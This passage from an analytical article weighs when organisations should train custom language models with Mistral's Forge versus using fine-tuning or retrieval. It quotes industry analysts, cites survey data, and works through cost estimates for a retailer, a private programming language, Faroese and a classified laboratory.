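Tulika Sheel, of the market research company Kadence International, said that building models from scratch would be realistic only for a few large companies with money, AI talent and unusual data. For most others, she expected fine-tuning and RAG to remain more practical, though she also saw a use for custom models in heavily regulated industries and multilingual organizations. Her objection to building from scratch applies more to press descriptions of Forge than to the product, because Forge customers can fine-tune an existing model.

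Faisal Kawoosa, founder of the research firm Techarc, predicted experiments but no serious deployments for at least two years, until March 2028 or later. HTX's use of Phoenix arguably counts as a serious deployment, but it predates Forge. Mistral has not listed its 100 custom models, so they are weak evidence against his forecast.

Neil Shah, of Counterpoint Research, was the most favourable. He said existing models for sectors such as finance and healthcare don't give customers enough sovereignty, and that fully customized models can be more accurate than RAG. His point about sovereignty is reasonable for customers who can't use an outside cloud. Customized models are more accurate on some tasks, but EVE's results with documents show this isn't true in general.

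Surveys suggest that few companies train models, though good figures are scarce. For its 2024 report on generative AI in business, the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 IT decision-makers in the US and found that companies had fine-tuned only 9% of their production models, while adoption of RAG had reached 51%. The survey is two years old, and Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, which sells general-purpose models. The 9% is also a share of models, so we can't infer from it what share of companies had trained one. Continued pre-training is much harder than fine-tuning, so presumably even fewer models had gone through it.

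### Testing the argument on four cases

| Premise | Customer-service assistant | Private programming language | Small national language | Classified laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable missing knowledge | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documents aren't enough | Rarely true | Often true, but test first | True | Depends on the task |
| Worth the cost | Only at very high volume | If enough engineers benefit | Hard to measure in money | Often, if the task is important |
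| Improvement lasts | Only with retraining | Long enough for a single migration | Uncertain | Until a better open model arrives |
| Forge is the best way | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Most plausible here |

#### A customer-service assistant

Patience uses customer service as his example of work that doesn't require custom training. Intercom seems to be a counterexample, but it sells customer service to thousands of companies and can spread the cost of training across all of them. A retailer that answers only its own customers would have to bear the whole cost itself.

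Suppose the retailer has 100,000 conversations a month, and a custom model would resolve two percentage points more of them, as Apex did. If each of those 2,000 conversations a month would otherwise cost €5 of an employee's time, the improvement is worth €120,000 a year, well below what even the pump firm's smaller project would cost.

The retailer could also rent a specialized model. Intercom offers direct access to Apex in contracts that start at $250,000 a year (about €215,000), according to *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*. That is also more than the two-point improvement is worth, although lower running costs might make up some of the difference. For most retailers, a general-purpose model with good documents and access to the order database is the sensible choice.

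#### A private programming language

This is the strongest commercial case for training, but the Cangjie experiment suggests that the company should first try a strong model without further training, giving it the manual and a way to run its code.

If the model still makes too many mistakes, training could save a lot of money. Twenty engineers who each work 220 days a year at €800 a day cost €3.52 million a year. If training saved a tenth of their time compared with the best untrained model, it would be worth €352,000 a year, about the same as the pump firm's budget before Mistral's fees.

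The improvement might not need to last long, either. A company that wants to translate its old code into a modern language, as Ericsson does, needs the model only until the migration is finished. If a better general-purpose model appears two years later, the company has lost nothing. A hedge fund that plans to keep writing in its private language, however, would have to retrain its model regularly.

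#### A small national language

Suppose the government of the Faroe Islands wants a model that writes good Faroese, which roughly 70,000 people speak. Retrieval can supply Faroese laws but won't make a model fluent. Training can help a great deal, even with a language that has far more speakers. Training raised Phoenix's score for translating into Tamil by about a third.

The government shouldn't train a model from scratch, because there isn't enough Faroese text. *Transfer to a Low-Resource Language via Close Relatives* (Snæbjarnarson et al., 2023) found that using data and models from other Scandinavian languages, including Icelandic, substantially improved results in Faroese. A base model already good at Icelandic would therefore be a sensible choice.

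The government could also clean its Faroese text and publish it under a licence that lets any developer use it. If the next general-purpose models then learned good Faroese, the government would have achieved its aim without paying to maintain a custom model. A private company such as a pump manufacturer doesn't have this option, because publishing its archive would give its advantage to competitors. The government might still want its own model in the meantime, or for confidential work, but it should publish the text first.

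#### A classified laboratory

The laboratory can't send its secret documents to a closed model on someone else's cloud, so it has to compare a custom model with the best open-weight model it can run on its own systems. That makes training more attractive, because the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. On the harder FrontierCode test, the closed model Opus 5.5 scored more than twice as high as any open-weight model in the published results.

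The laboratory still may not need to train a model for every task. If staff mainly want to find passages in old reports, an open model with good search may be enough without further training. Training makes more sense for recognizing unusual sensor data, writing code for secret equipment or working in a language that public models handle badly.

Forge is most competitive here because it offers both on-premises training and experienced staff. A laboratory with its own researchers could use free tools and choose any open model, but one without them might wait years to recruit a team. Before signing, the laboratory should test an open-weight model on real tasks, with the same documents and tools but without further training. If it has no cleared staff who can judge the answers, it should hire them first, because Mistral's scientists would need them too.
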